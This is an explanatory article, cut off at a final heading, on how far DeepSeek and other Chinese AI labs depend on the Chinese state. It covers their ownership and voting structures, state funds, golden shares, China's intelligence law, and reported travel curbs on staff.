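# How independent are DeepSeek and other Chinese AI labs from the Chinese state?

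## How DeepSeek began and what Chinese law lets the state ask of it

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It builds large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and releases them with open weights, which means that anyone can download a model's parameters and run it on their own machines. Few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek before January 2025, when its reasoning model R1 came close to the best American systems and technology shares fell around the world. People have disagreed since then about whether it is a private research lab with a rich founder, a national champion (a company that a government favours and protects because its success serves national aims) or, as a few say, an arm of the Chinese state. There are similar doubts about other Chinese labs, from internet giants such as Alibaba,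 ByteDance and Tencent to younger firms such as Zhipu and Moonshot, but most of the argument has been about DeepSeek.

### High-Flyer's money

Liang Wenfeng studied AI at Zhejiang University and made his fortune in quantitative trading, where software picks the trades. High-Flyer, the hedge fund he co-founded in 2015, was managing about 100 billion yuan by 2021. It was also buying more computing power than trading alone could explain. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), an interview with Liang for the Chinese business outlet Waves, reports that the fund set up an AI company in 2019, spent about 200 million yuan on Firefly I, a cluster with 1,100 graphics processors, and two years later spent a billion yuan on Firefly II, which had roughly 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. By one Chinese press count, no more than five companies in the country had over 10,000 such processors at the time.

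In May 2023 High-Flyer named its new model-building organisation DeepSeek and lent it some staff. Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’*, an early-2025 study of the lab's corporate network, found two DeepSeek companies, one set up in Beijing that May and the other, which wholly owns it, set up in Hangzhou a month later.

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Scanlon, 2025), an article by a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the state a bigger part in the founding. It argues that Beijing's 2021 crackdown on speculative investment forced High-Flyer to pivot to AI research to align itself with government priorities. But High-Flyer already had its AI company and its first cluster before the crackdown. The crackdown may well have given the fund another reason to pursue AI, but it can't have been the original one.

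In 2023, Liang gave curiosity as his reason. When Yu asked where the research money came from, he named High-Flyer as "one of our funders" and said he was talking to others. He thought venture capitalists were a bad match because they needed an exit and wanted products quickly. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of Liang's July 2024 interview with the same outlet, describes the lab as fully funded by High-Flyer, so the talks with other funders had evidently brought in no money. In that interview, Liang says he has no financing plans in the short term: "Money has never been the problem for us." He says the problem is the American ban on shipping advanced chips to China. By March 2025 he was still holding investors off, now to keep control, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Why DeepSeek’s CEO is turning down millions in funding* (Gülen, 2025).

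In both interviews, Liang says the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, and that products can wait. In the 2024 interview he also expresses national feeling, saying that Chinese companies spent thirty years relying on other people's inventions, that China should become a contributor, and that somebody there has to work at the technical frontier. He directs these remarks at the habits of Chinese business and scarcely mentions the state.

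Government funding comes up in a transcript that spread across Chinese social media in July 2026, supposedly of a four-hour meeting Liang held with investors that May. In the English version from Momentum Works, a Singapore consultancy, an investor asks whether DeepSeek has a role model such as Bell Labs, the former research arm of the American telephone monopoly. Liang answers that Bell Labs did not have to support itself financially but DeepSeek does, because "the government won't give me a single cent". DeepSeek did not confirm the document (Feng, 2026, in the South China Morning Post), and Bloomberg could not verify it. But *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) cites people close to the talks as saying that Liang suspended a second funding round partly out of frustration at the posts, which suggests the transcript was not entirely made up.

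Taken literally, the remark is hard to reconcile with the funding round he was promoting, whose investors included the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund (the National AI fund), a state fund launched in 2025 with 60 billion yuan. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* interprets the line as reassurance for investors that DeepSeek would watch its finances because nobody would rescue it. This reading seems right. The same essay cites phrases such as "historic mission" in Liang's talk of breaking China's dependence on foreign hardware, and concludes that he has "somewhat settled into the national-champion role" without wanting to be a showpiece for it.

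### What "independent" could mean

Independence is hard to judge partly because it involves four separate questions. The first is who owns the company and controls its votes. The second is whether officials can tell its managers and staff what to do, whether or not the state holds shares. The third is whom its work serves, such as paying customers, researchers abroad or the Chinese army. The fourth is what the law could compel if an agency chose to use it, even if none has so far. The answer to one question doesn't settle the others. For example, Liang could hold every share and still have to give up his passport when an official asked for it, while a state fund could own a tenth of the company and never vote against him.

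The evidence needs a test as well. A fact helps to decide between "private firm" and "state instrument" only if it would look different under each. In the language of probability, a fact F changes the odds like this:

new odds of "instrument" = old odds × P(F | instrument) ÷ P(F | private firm)

If F is about as likely either way, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change, even if F sounds sinister.

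Liang's early interviews meet this test adequately. In 2023 DeepSeek had no foreign critics to reassure, and a Chinese start-up short of recruits and money would normally have advertised any state backing it had. His silence about such backing at the time is therefore some evidence that there was none. His statements to investors in 2026 are weaker evidence, because billions of dollars were at stake and US officials were listening.

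### The National Intelligence Law

The law cited most often in this argument is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 8 requires that work to respect human rights and protect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask the organisations and citizens concerned for "necessary support, assistance, and cooperation". The Chinese verb translated here as "ask", *yaoqiu*, can mean either "request" or "demand".

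On the strong reading, this obliges every Chinese company to help the intelligence services whenever they ask. In a hearing recorded at openparliament.ca, a Canadian member of parliament said the law compels all Chinese nationals, at home and abroad, to collaborate on request. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a paper published by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, gives a similar but more careful reading. It describes a principle in the law that everyone is responsible for state security, provided the agencies act within their proper authority. It also cites Article 16, which allows officers to enter restricted premises, question people and read or collect files.

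The law's definitions support the strong reading. Murray Scot Tanner's *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, published in Lawfare soon after the law appeared, showed that it ties intelligence work to Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" idea of national security. That idea covers economics, technology and culture as well as military matters, so almost any request could fit. The law also lets the authorities detain or prosecute people who "obstruct" intelligence work. Tanner found that it doesn't say whether merely failing to help is obstruction, which a reluctant company would want to know.

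Gu Bin, a legal scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, has argued that foreigners misread the law, particularly Article 7. The case for a narrower reading rests on the law's wording. Article 7 states a general duty, qualified by "in accordance with law", Article 14 covers only what is "necessary", Article 8 protects the company's own lawful interests, and the penalties are for obstruction. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) treated Gu's piece as part of an official campaign to defend the law abroad. It replied that the Party has previously called on ordinary citizens to defend the country against unspecified threats, and that people died as a result.

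Some Western specialists in Chinese law also play down the intelligence law, but for a different reason. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School has argued that it matters much less than its fame suggests, and Donald Clarke of George Washington University made a related point in 2019 about the telecoms company Huawei. If the Party badly wants something from a firm, it can use licences, tax inspectors, the police and threats to the founder's personal safety, and no Chinese court is likely to stop it. On this view, DeepSeek would be about as exposed as it is now even if the intelligence law were harmless.

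I̶n̶ ̶p̶r̶a̶c̶t̶i̶c̶e̶

 the deflationary view seems the stronger one, and it is no comfort to anyone worried about what DeepSeek might have to hand over. It does mean that the statute can't sort one company from another. The law binds DeepSeek exactly as it binds Alibaba or a noodle shop. America's counterintelligence centre, the NCSC (2023), even warned that China's security laws may compel the Chinese employees of American firms to assist, and nobody takes those firms for instruments of Beijing.

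### The Party inside the company

Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and the Party's constitution calls for one wherever three or more full members work. Three members are enough to form a branch, but a full Party committee normally requires a hundred. The duty applies to private and foreign-owned firms as well as state-owned ones.

The Party organisation's role depends on who owns the firm. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party constitution gives it the job of discussing and deciding major matters. In a private firm, it is supposed to carry out Party policy, see that the company obeys the law, lead the trade union and look after the interests of "all parties". In many private firms, this amounts to study sessions and volunteering. A company can give it a larger role in its articles of association, and the Party secretary may then have a real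 say over appointments or strategy.

Very little is publicly known about any Party organisation at DeepSeek. Jamestown Foundation looked for the lab's ties to the Party-state and found certificates and a seat on a standards project, but no Party organisation. One probably exists, or ought to. Jamestown puts the Beijing company's staff at between 100 and 499, and around one Chinese adult in eleven belongs to the Party, so the company could easily have the three members needed for one. Because a branch is so likely, we would learn almost nothing from confirming that it exists. We would learn more from evidence that its secretary vetted research plans, or that major decisions went to a Party committee before they went to Liang.

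### The meetings with Li Qiang and Xi Jinping

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a symposium in Beijing where Premier Li Qiang heard comments on the draft government work report, the premier's yearly policy statement to the legislature. CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster, described the guests as experts, entrepreneurs and people from education, science, culture, health and sport. Footage showed a young-looking Liang among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state conglomerates, according to the Reuters profile *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* (Fidelity). The invitation must have gone out before R1 made him famous, so someone in government had already noticed the lab.

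But the premier holds this meeting every year. In 2018 Li Keqiang, then premier, heard from nine representatives, including the president of Wuhan University (State Council, 2018). In January 2024 the AI entrepreneur who spoke was Li Yanhong, the founder of Baidu (Science and Technology Daily, 2024). Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs symposium to solicit opinions on draft gov't work report* (2026) describes another of these meetings. Both state favourites and private companies that had just done something impressive could expect an invitation.

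Four weeks later, on 17 February 2025, Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs. Pekingnology's *Xi's speech to private entrepreneurs in Feb 2025 now available* (2025) lists the six who spoke: the heads of Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the farming group New Hope, the chip designer Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and the phone maker Xiaomi. Liang did not speak, but television pictures showed him in the audience, along with Pony Ma of Tencent and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba.

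Jack Ma's presence suggests that past trouble with the state did not rule out an invitation. During the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020, the authorities stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute and fined Alibaba 2.8 billion dollars, as *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) recounts. Xi's speech offered the guests fair access to markets and a part in national research projects, and asked them to love the country and be grateful for the Party's policies. Singer and Sheehan think this sort of attention can bring AI developers money and a hearing with policymakers, but also tighter control. They see the reported travel limits on DeepSeek staff as an early sign of that control.

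### The "national high-tech enterprise" argument

Scanlon draws a stronger conclusion from the official record, arguing that China clearly saw DeepSeek as "a champion of its technological ambitions". Scanlon's evidence is that Zhejiang province named the lab a "national high-tech enterprise" in December 2023 and that the premier asked for Liang's opinions in early 2024. But the premier's meeting with Liang took place in January 2025. And according to Jamestown's more careful account, the high-tech enterprise certificate went to an affiliate, Hangzhou High-Flyer Technology, which received it in 2020 and again in 2023. Certificates last three years, so the second award looks like a renewal.

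The larger difficulty is that the status is common. Firms qualify by meeting thresholds for research spending, technical staff and intellectual property, and the main benefit is a corporate tax rate of 15 per cent instead of the 25 per cent most companies pay. Jamestown's own notes list 8,463 companies certified in Zhejiang in 2020 and 13,191 in 2023. Xi told the entrepreneurs in February 2025 that more than 420,000 private firms nationwide held the title, over 92 per cent of all holders, which puts the total near 457,000. A trading firm full of programmers would be expected to have the certificate, so its ratio in the odds formula is close enough to 1 to ignore.

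Jamestown claims less than Scanlon does. It treats official recognition chiefly as a sign that a firm is technically strong, and says it is debatable how much state approval contributed to DeepSeek's rise. It finds nothing to support online rumours that the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has an institute a few doors from the Beijing office, was secretly behind the lab. Its strongest evidence of a link to the state is that Beijing DeepSeek was one of thirty main drafters of a national standard on automated decisions that use personal data, a far smaller group than the 457,000 mentioned earlier. However, a company whose products might fall under a standard has its own reasons to help write it.

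Scanlon has stronger evidence of state support for industry in general. Chinese governments had set up more than 2,100 guidance funds by 2022 to steer capital into chosen industries, and at least 17 provinces, including Zhejiang, promised AI companies vouchers for computing time. But none of this support has been shown to have reached DeepSeek. The vouchers were also worth at most about $300,000 per company, while High-Flyer had spent about $137 million on its two Firefly clusters.

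In *Dario Amodei + DeepSeek’s New Burdens*, an early-2025 piece for ChinaTalk, Smith called the evidence of state involvement "flimsy" and said that one meeting with the premier did not confirm close ties. Smith listed better signs to watch for: a golden share (a tiny state holding with special rights, such as a veto) or a state seat on the board, direct funding from a government AI fund, privileged access to computing power or data, and large government contracts. An ordinary private firm could go for years without any of these, so each would be at least weak evidence of state involvement. Smith named a new 60-billion-yuan state AI fund as a possible source of funding. The National AI fund, which is that size, bought a stake in DeepSeek in 2026.

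## Who owns the labs and who holds the votes

The National AI fund owned only about 0.28% of DeepSeek's main company in July 2026 and 0.39% in November. But reports on the terms of DeepSeek's first funding round describe the fund as the only outside investor with a vote, so its stake seems to be more than a small financial bet. Chinese company filings settle only part of the question.

### How to read a Chinese share register

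Every mainland company files its shareholders and registered capital with a government registry that anyone can search. Many shareholders are themselves companies or partnerships with filings of their own, so a researcher can climb from one register to the next until the chain ends at a person, a government office or the border. Look-through ownership multiplies the percentages along each chain, then adds up the chains that end at the same owner:

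look-through interest = sum over all chains of (share at step 1 × share at step 2 × ...)

In November 2026, Tencent had an indirect interest of about 4% in DeepSeek through two partnerships. It had 9.57% of the partnership that second-round investors joined, which owned 17.27% of DeepSeek, giving Tencent 1.65%. It also had about a third of the first-round partnership, which owned 7.04% of DeepSeek, giving it roughly 2.3% more.

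Most of the figures that allow a comparison between labs come from WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026). WireScreen sells this kind of data, so a report about hidden state money also advertises its product. But its DeepSeek figure is consistent with a later filing. WireScreen put Liang's look-through interest at 81.6% in August. In November the company's registered capital rose from 16.45 to 19.92 million yuan and all the new capital went to outside investors, so each existing stake should have fallen to 82.6% of its previous size. That would leave Liang with 67.4%, and IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site, gives 67.42% after the November filing.

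WireScreen is inconsistent about where the Zhipu figures come from, though they should be even more reliable because Zhipu is listed in Hong Kong and had to publish a prospectus. WireScreen attributes government bodies' 4.9% stake to the prospectus in one place, but elsewhere describes every Zhipu percentage except the founders' 30.2% as its own calculation.

Look-through figures can also mislead when the arithmetic is right. WireScreen attributes 1.7% and 1.0% of DeepSeek to two of Tencent's founders, Pony Ma and Xu Chenye, and calls this personal exposure. The combined 2.7% is almost exactly the stake in DeepSeek that Tencent held in August through its third of the first-round partnership. Chinese internet groups commonly register their mainland companies in the names of founders, who are bound by contract to the listed parent, so WireScreen has probably attributed Tencent's investment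 to the two founders personally.

Economic interest, votes and control should be measured separately. Economic interest is a claim on profits and on the proceeds of a sale. Votes count at shareholders' meetings. Control is the ability to decide what the company does, and it can come from a veto, a board seat or a contract that does not appear in any register.

DeepSeek's two investor partnerships are limited partnerships, in which the limited partners supply the money and a general partner manages the partnership and casts its votes. Yicai, a Shanghai business outlet, found that both have the same general partner, a company in which Liang owns 99%. When the second-round investors joined their partnership, that company's share of it fell from 83.33% to 0.0001%, according to Guo Wenqing's *Who Are the 31 Investors in DeepSeek's Second Round?* (2026), a Hangzhou news report. Because the company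 is still the general partner, Liang controls how the partnership votes its 17.27% of DeepSeek.

### The first round: one small vote

High-Flyer funded DeepSeek until June 2026, when the lab first took outside money. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang himself put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised. Tencent supplied about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The National AI fund contributed just under 1 billion, or 2% of the total. Earlier speculation that the state's semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, would lead the round proved wrong.

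The commercial investors had to put their money into the partnership that Liang runs. They gave up their votes and agreed not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. The National AI fund bought its shares directly in the operating company and kept its vote.

A vote of that size gives the fund almost no power on its own. Chinese company law normally requires a two-thirds majority for the most important decisions, such as a merger or a change to the articles of association, so a shareholder needs more than a third of the votes to block one. The fund would need a special right, such as a veto written into a shareholders' agreement, to have any real power. Such a right would effectively make its stake a golden share, but nobody has reported one.

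The closest thing to a report of one is *DeepSeek's Paradox* (2026), a column on the business site Huxiu, which says the fund can vote on matters of computing power. But the column also says Liang holds 100% of the votes, which is hard to reconcile with the fund having any, and it notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the terms. It says the other investors received no board seats but does not say whether the fund did.

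The National AI fund may hold its stake directly for procedural reasons. *DeepSeek's Hundred-Billion Financing Lands* (STAR Market Daily, 2026), a report on the second round, cites a source who said that one state investor stayed out because its own requirements ruled out investing through the partnership. If the National AI fund had a similar rule, it would have needed a direct stake whether or not it wanted influence. DeepSeek still made an exception for the national fund and apparently made none for the other investor, so the fund's standing mattered. The episode also suggests that DeepSeek could let a state investor stay out rather than change its terms.

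### The second round: far more state money

DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan in October 2026, more than twice as much as in its first round. State-owned investors supplied about 27% of it, up from 2% in June. Those figures come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, which the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026) summarised in detail. The National AI fund invested another billion yuan, again directly. The November filings name China Mobile, China Telecom and an entity under the brokerage Citic Securities among the other investors, as Yicai Global reports in *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

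It would be a mistake to conclude that the state now owns 27% of DeepSeek. The partnership for this round has about 17.3% of the company, so the state's part comes to:

0.27 × 17.3% ≈ 4.7% of DeepSeek

According to STAR Market Daily's breakdown of the register, China Mobile and the Citic Securities entity each hold 7.65% of the partnership, a fund linked to China Life holds 4.78%, China Telecom 2.87%, two vehicles of the investment bank CICC together 1.91%, and a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC 1.60%. Together they hold 26.5% of the partnership, or 4.6% of DeepSeek. The National AI fund's direct holding brings the total to almost exactly 5%, only slightly more than Tencent holds alone.

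Even that figure depends on what counts as the state. China Mobile, Citic Securities and several of the others are listed companies with private shareholders, so counting only the government's share of each company would give a lower figure. Including other chains of ownership would raise it. *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round* (Securities Times, 2026) noted that big state banks had acquired indirect interests in the first round through the National Green Development Fund. The 2% reported for that round evidently excludes those interests, since it is about what the National AI fund alone contributed.

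Guo reports that the second-round investors have no votes in DeepSeek either, and the technology outlet TMTPost describes all of them as limited partners. But DeepSeek has published no terms and the partnership agreement is private, so outsiders can't tell whether it gives an investor such as China Mobile a right to be consulted or to approve certain decisions. DeepSeek has reportedly hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai, which would require it to disclose much of this in a prospectus.

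That job gives Citic Securities an ordinary commercial reason to invest. The telecoms companies sell cloud services and could also expect business from DeepSeek. They invested alongside Tencent, the phone maker vivo and the food-delivery company Meituan, through the same partnership. STAR Market Daily reports that investors who asked for better terms were mostly told there was no room to negotiate, and that DeepSeek vetted the people behind the funds and rejected at least one whom several fund managers wanted. It also reports that many investors gave support for Chinese models as one of their reasons. That is some evidence that they see DeepSeek as a national champion, but with so little bargaining power, they don't seem to be taking control of the company.

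### Moonshot, Zhipu, StepFun and MiniMax

DeepSeek has less state capital than some labs that attract much less suspicion. The figures below are WireScreen's from August 2026, before DeepSeek's second round.

| Lab | Founders' position | State holding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang has 81.6% of the Hangzhou company | 0.28% |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin has 51.8% of the Beijing company | 18.1%, across eighteen government bodies |
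| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together have 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
| StepFun | Unclear until a new register appears | Shanghai state investors, percentages unknown |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie has 22.7% of the shares but a majority of the votes | No figure given |

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has the largest known state interest, at 18.1%. None of its thirteen direct shareholders is a government body, so the state's stake appears only when WireScreen traces investment funds and partnerships back to their investors. The largest part, 7.4%, belongs to the National Council for Social Security Fund, which invests China's pension reserves. Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7%, and the smallest holder, a district asset office, has 0.1%.

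Those bodies invest through other investors. A pension fund that invests in a venture fund normally lets the fund's manager vote the shares, as American public pension funds do when they invest in Silicon Valley. The governments behind guidance funds, however, often attach conditions, such as opening an office in the sponsoring city. WireScreen puts guidance funds' interest in Moonshot at 3.6% and state enterprises' interest at 4.5%, and records both separately from the 18.1%.

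Moonshot was set up with a holding company abroad above its Beijing business, and Chinese filings cover only the Beijing company. So 18.1% of the Beijing company could be a quite different share of Moonshot as a whole. Alibaba's stake is unconfirmed, with press reports putting it anywhere from the mid-teens to 36%.

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University's computer science department, and the US government has put it on the Entity List. Government bodies hold 4.9% of Zhipu and Tsinghua, a public university, holds 3.5%, for a total of 8.4%. That is less than half of Moonshot's figure, but the shares may matter more in a vote because Zhipu's founder group holds only 30.2% and, unlike Liang, could need other shareholders' support.

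StepFun is the hardest of the five labs to judge. Shanghai state investment vehicles, Pudong Venture Capital and China Life joined its funding round in January 2026, and three months later it dismantled its foreign holding structure and became a joint-stock company. WireScreen calls it "state-backed" but has no percentages from the new shareholder register, so the state's stake could be trivial or the largest of the five.

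MiniMax's founder, Yan, controls the company through shares with extra votes. If a founder owns 20 of a company's 100 shares and each of those 20 carries ten votes, the founder has 200 votes against 80 for everyone else, or 71%. Yan held 72.1% of the votes when MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Alibaba, the largest outside shareholder with 12.6%, could not outvote Yan even with every other investor on its side.

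### Golden shares at the large platforms

The state can influence a company with little equity if it has negotiated special rights. Its reported golden shares in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are stakes of about 1% in particular mainland subsidiaries. The buyer is usually an entity linked to the China Internet Investment Fund, which the country's internet regulator helped set up.

In April 2021 a state-owned investor took 1% of the ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing that holds licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and the news app Toutiao. The investor gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors and chose an official from the internet regulator. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that a similar investor had bought 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao, an Alibaba media subsidiary, and that talks about a stake in a Tencent unit were under way. Later that year a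 state-owned fund reportedly took 1% of a Tencent culture and media company in Shenzhen.

The full terms of these three stakes are not public. The social network Weibo has disclosed more about a similar stake because it is listed in the United States. That stake, 1% of a Weibo subsidiary, came with one of three board seats and a veto over certain content decisions and future fundraising. Rights like those would give the regulator far more influence than 18.1% of Moonshot spread over eighteen offices. They also suggest that the regulator wanted a say over news and video. Alibaba's golden share is in a media business, while its Qwen models come from its cloud division.

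Cheng and Lim (2025) find this pattern more widely in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*. They used company constitutions and case studies of firms including Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, and concluded that the Chinese state typically takes minority stakes in AI companies and influences strategic decisions through board seats and preferred shares, while founders continue to run the business. They acknowledge that public documents can't reveal every channel of influence.

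### What a minority stake is for

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, sees the National AI fund's investment in DeepSeek as part of "platform state capitalism", an idea she developed with S. Alex Yang of London Business School. In her view, the Chinese government manages innovation much as a technology company manages a digital platform. It attracts firms with subsidies, regulates their dealings with one another and makes it hard for them to leave. She therefore thinks that asking how much control the stake buys misses its purpose. Writing in The Wire China in 2026, as the fund was negotiating the investment, she also called it "naive" to see the deal as simple support for a national champion.

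Zhang compares the fund with Alibaba, which has paid for some of its stakes in AI start-ups partly in cloud computing credits, tying the start-ups to its servers. The fund invests across the whole industry, from chip design to applications. Its money came from the third phase of the Big Fund, which was meant to free China from foreign chip suppliers. If DeepSeek's widely used open models run well on Chinese chips, more developers will want those chips. A stake in DeepSeek helps the state coordinate the lab's work with that of hardware makers, and Zhang points to reports that DeepSeek adapted its V4 models to Huawei's Ascend processors.

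Unlike a theory about buying control, this explains why the fund would bother with a fraction of a percent. But the timing weakens Zhang's example. DeepSeek released the V4 preview in April 2026, according to STAR Market Daily's July report on the first round, and the fund's money arrived only that summer. The stake can't have caused work that was already done, although the prospect of it might have helped. DeepSeek also had its own reason to support Huawei's chips, since American export controls could cut it off from Nvidia's.

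State investors' money has not tied DeepSeek to Chinese hardware either. According to The Information, one reason the lab doubled its second funding round was that the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen from about 15 million to 19 million yuan in four months. DeepSeek evidently expects to keep buying Nvidia equipment with funds that include state investors' money.

The sceptical view that minority investors gain little control best fits DeepSeek's voting arrangements. Tencent has invested in all five labs in the table, and they still compete with its own models. Unlike Tencent, a government shareholder also has the state's other means of pressure, but the state could use those on DeepSeek without owning any shares, so the stake adds little.

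The best evidence for Zhang's reading would be a case where DeepSeek accepted a worse model or a later release to help the domestic chip industry. Such a case wouldn't appear in a share register, but it might appear in accounts of what officials have asked the labs to do.

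## What Chinese officials have required of the labs

Most accounts of Chinese officials giving orders to AI labs come from unnamed people who spoke to foreign reporters. The published rules and orders are stronger evidence, though they cover less. Anyone can test the effect of the content rules by asking a Chinese chatbot about Tiananmen Square.

### Passports and travel

The best-known demand, a limit on foreign travel by DeepSeek researchers, may have come from the company rather than the state. In March 2025, *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* (Osawa and Liu, 2025) reported in The Information, citing three people familiar with the company, that DeepSeek's executives had forbidden some of its model researchers to travel abroad freely. High-Flyer held the passports, according to NDTV's account of the same story. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek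 reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that nobody had established whether management or the authorities wanted the rule, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected.

The reported reason for the rule points towards officials. According to Singer and Sheehan, it was that these employees had access to information that could count as state secrets. A firm worried only about poaching would more naturally talk about trade secrets. Singer and Sheehan also report that Zhejiang officials told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek, which suited the company too. Officials and DeepSeek probably wanted much the same thing, so it may never be clear who imposed the rule.

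Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang warned AI researchers and executives not to visit the United States but did not ban travel there, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. They feared that travellers might reveal what Chinese labs could do, or that Washington might detain them as bargaining chips. The second fear had a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Huawei's finance chief at America's request.

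By May 2026, the state itself was reportedly demanding more. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), government agencies had begun requiring people in advanced AI work at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Tightens Overseas Travel Rules for AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) adds that officials chose people for their strategic importance, regardless of job title or employer. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, Reuters could not immediately verify the story (Ghosh, 2026), and Information Age noted that neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered requests for comment.

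The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that engineers hand their passports to their employers, sometimes under company policy and sometimes under government guidance, with little practical difference between the two. This is plausible, but the article may be unreliable on details, since it dates DeepSeek's passport rule to 2026 instead of 2025.

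In September, Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children now needed permission too, even for short trips. According to Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, Bloomberg cautioned that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether the rule applied to every restricted person's family.

China has long held the passports of academics, public employees and executives at state-owned companies, according to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026). Extending the practice to private labs makes their senior staff look more like state employees when they travel. If the reports are right, officials can now control something important about how these firms work without owning any of them. But a list based on a person's importance would include a gifted engineer at either DeepSeek or Alibaba, so it can't show that DeepSeek is closer to the state than Alibaba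 is.

### The published exit rule

China has a new published rule on leaving the country, which Premier Li Qiang signed in July 2026 and which took effect on 15 September, but it doesn't require what Bloomberg described. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other central departments bar citizens from leaving if they violate export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no time limit on the ban. Article 6 entitles the person to written reasons and an explanation of how to appeal, unless giving notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

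Song and Guan, lawyers writing for the Chinese firm Han Kun, say that the regulation creates no new system of exit approvals and that nobody may be barred from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. On that reading, the regulation can't be the legal basis for requiring engineers who have broken no rule to ask permission to travel. The older exit law is a better candidate, since it allows central departments to stop people whose departure might harm national security.

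China's outbound investment rules, in force since July 2026, restrict sending technical staff abroad or training people across borders in connection with prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. The rules apply to the transfer of technology, regardless of who employs the staff involved.

Officials may apply the exit rule more broadly than the lawyers' narrow reading suggests. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP, in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), that security offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders would learn how far the rule went only from actual cases.

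### Who may invest, and the Manus order

Two different people told Osawa and Liu for their 2025 story that the Zhejiang government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person. The story clearly attributed this screening to the state, unlike the passport rule. NDTV's version said the government was helping to decide who could invest, which is more than Osawa and Liu reported.

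DeepSeek took no outside money for another fifteen months, but Liang had his own reasons for refusing investors, so it is hard to know what the screening changed. According to reports on the October 2026 round, DeepSeek vetted investors itself. There is no public evidence that the province still had a list by then.

The state's clearest intervention in a deal involved Manus, a company that makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Manus was founded in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta bought it for more than $2 billion. On 27 April 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, announced that it had prohibited the investment and ordered the parties to undo it (Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026). Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks this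 was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI under the 2021 investment review rules.

Unlike the order, the reported treatment of the founders is not public. Reuters' sources said that chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao were called to Beijing in March to meet regulators and then barred from leaving China, according to Quartz (2026). Meta had maintained that the deal was legal. TechNode reported in *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) that by September Manus was operating independently again under its founding team.

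Governments block foreign takeovers fairly often. Nusca's article on the travel curbs lists a Dutch decision, from the same week, to stop an American company from buying the IT supplier Solvinity. It is much less common to undo a completed purchase of a company based in Singapore, or to keep the founders in the country while regulators decide. Manus had raised money from Tencent and venture funds, and Beijing still intervened after the company moved abroad. A Chinese founder who wanted to sell DeepSeek to an American buyer would have to expect the same treatment, however few shares the state held.

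Officials may have intervened in ordinary fundraising as well. According to The Next Web, the NDRC and other agencies told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance in April 2026 to reject American capital unless they had clearance. Li Chao, an NDRC spokesman, later said, "We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment." Deng's *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’* quotes Li as adding that foreign investment must not harm China's security. The report and the denial could both be true, because requiring approval for American money is not the same as banning foreign money.

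### Huawei's chips

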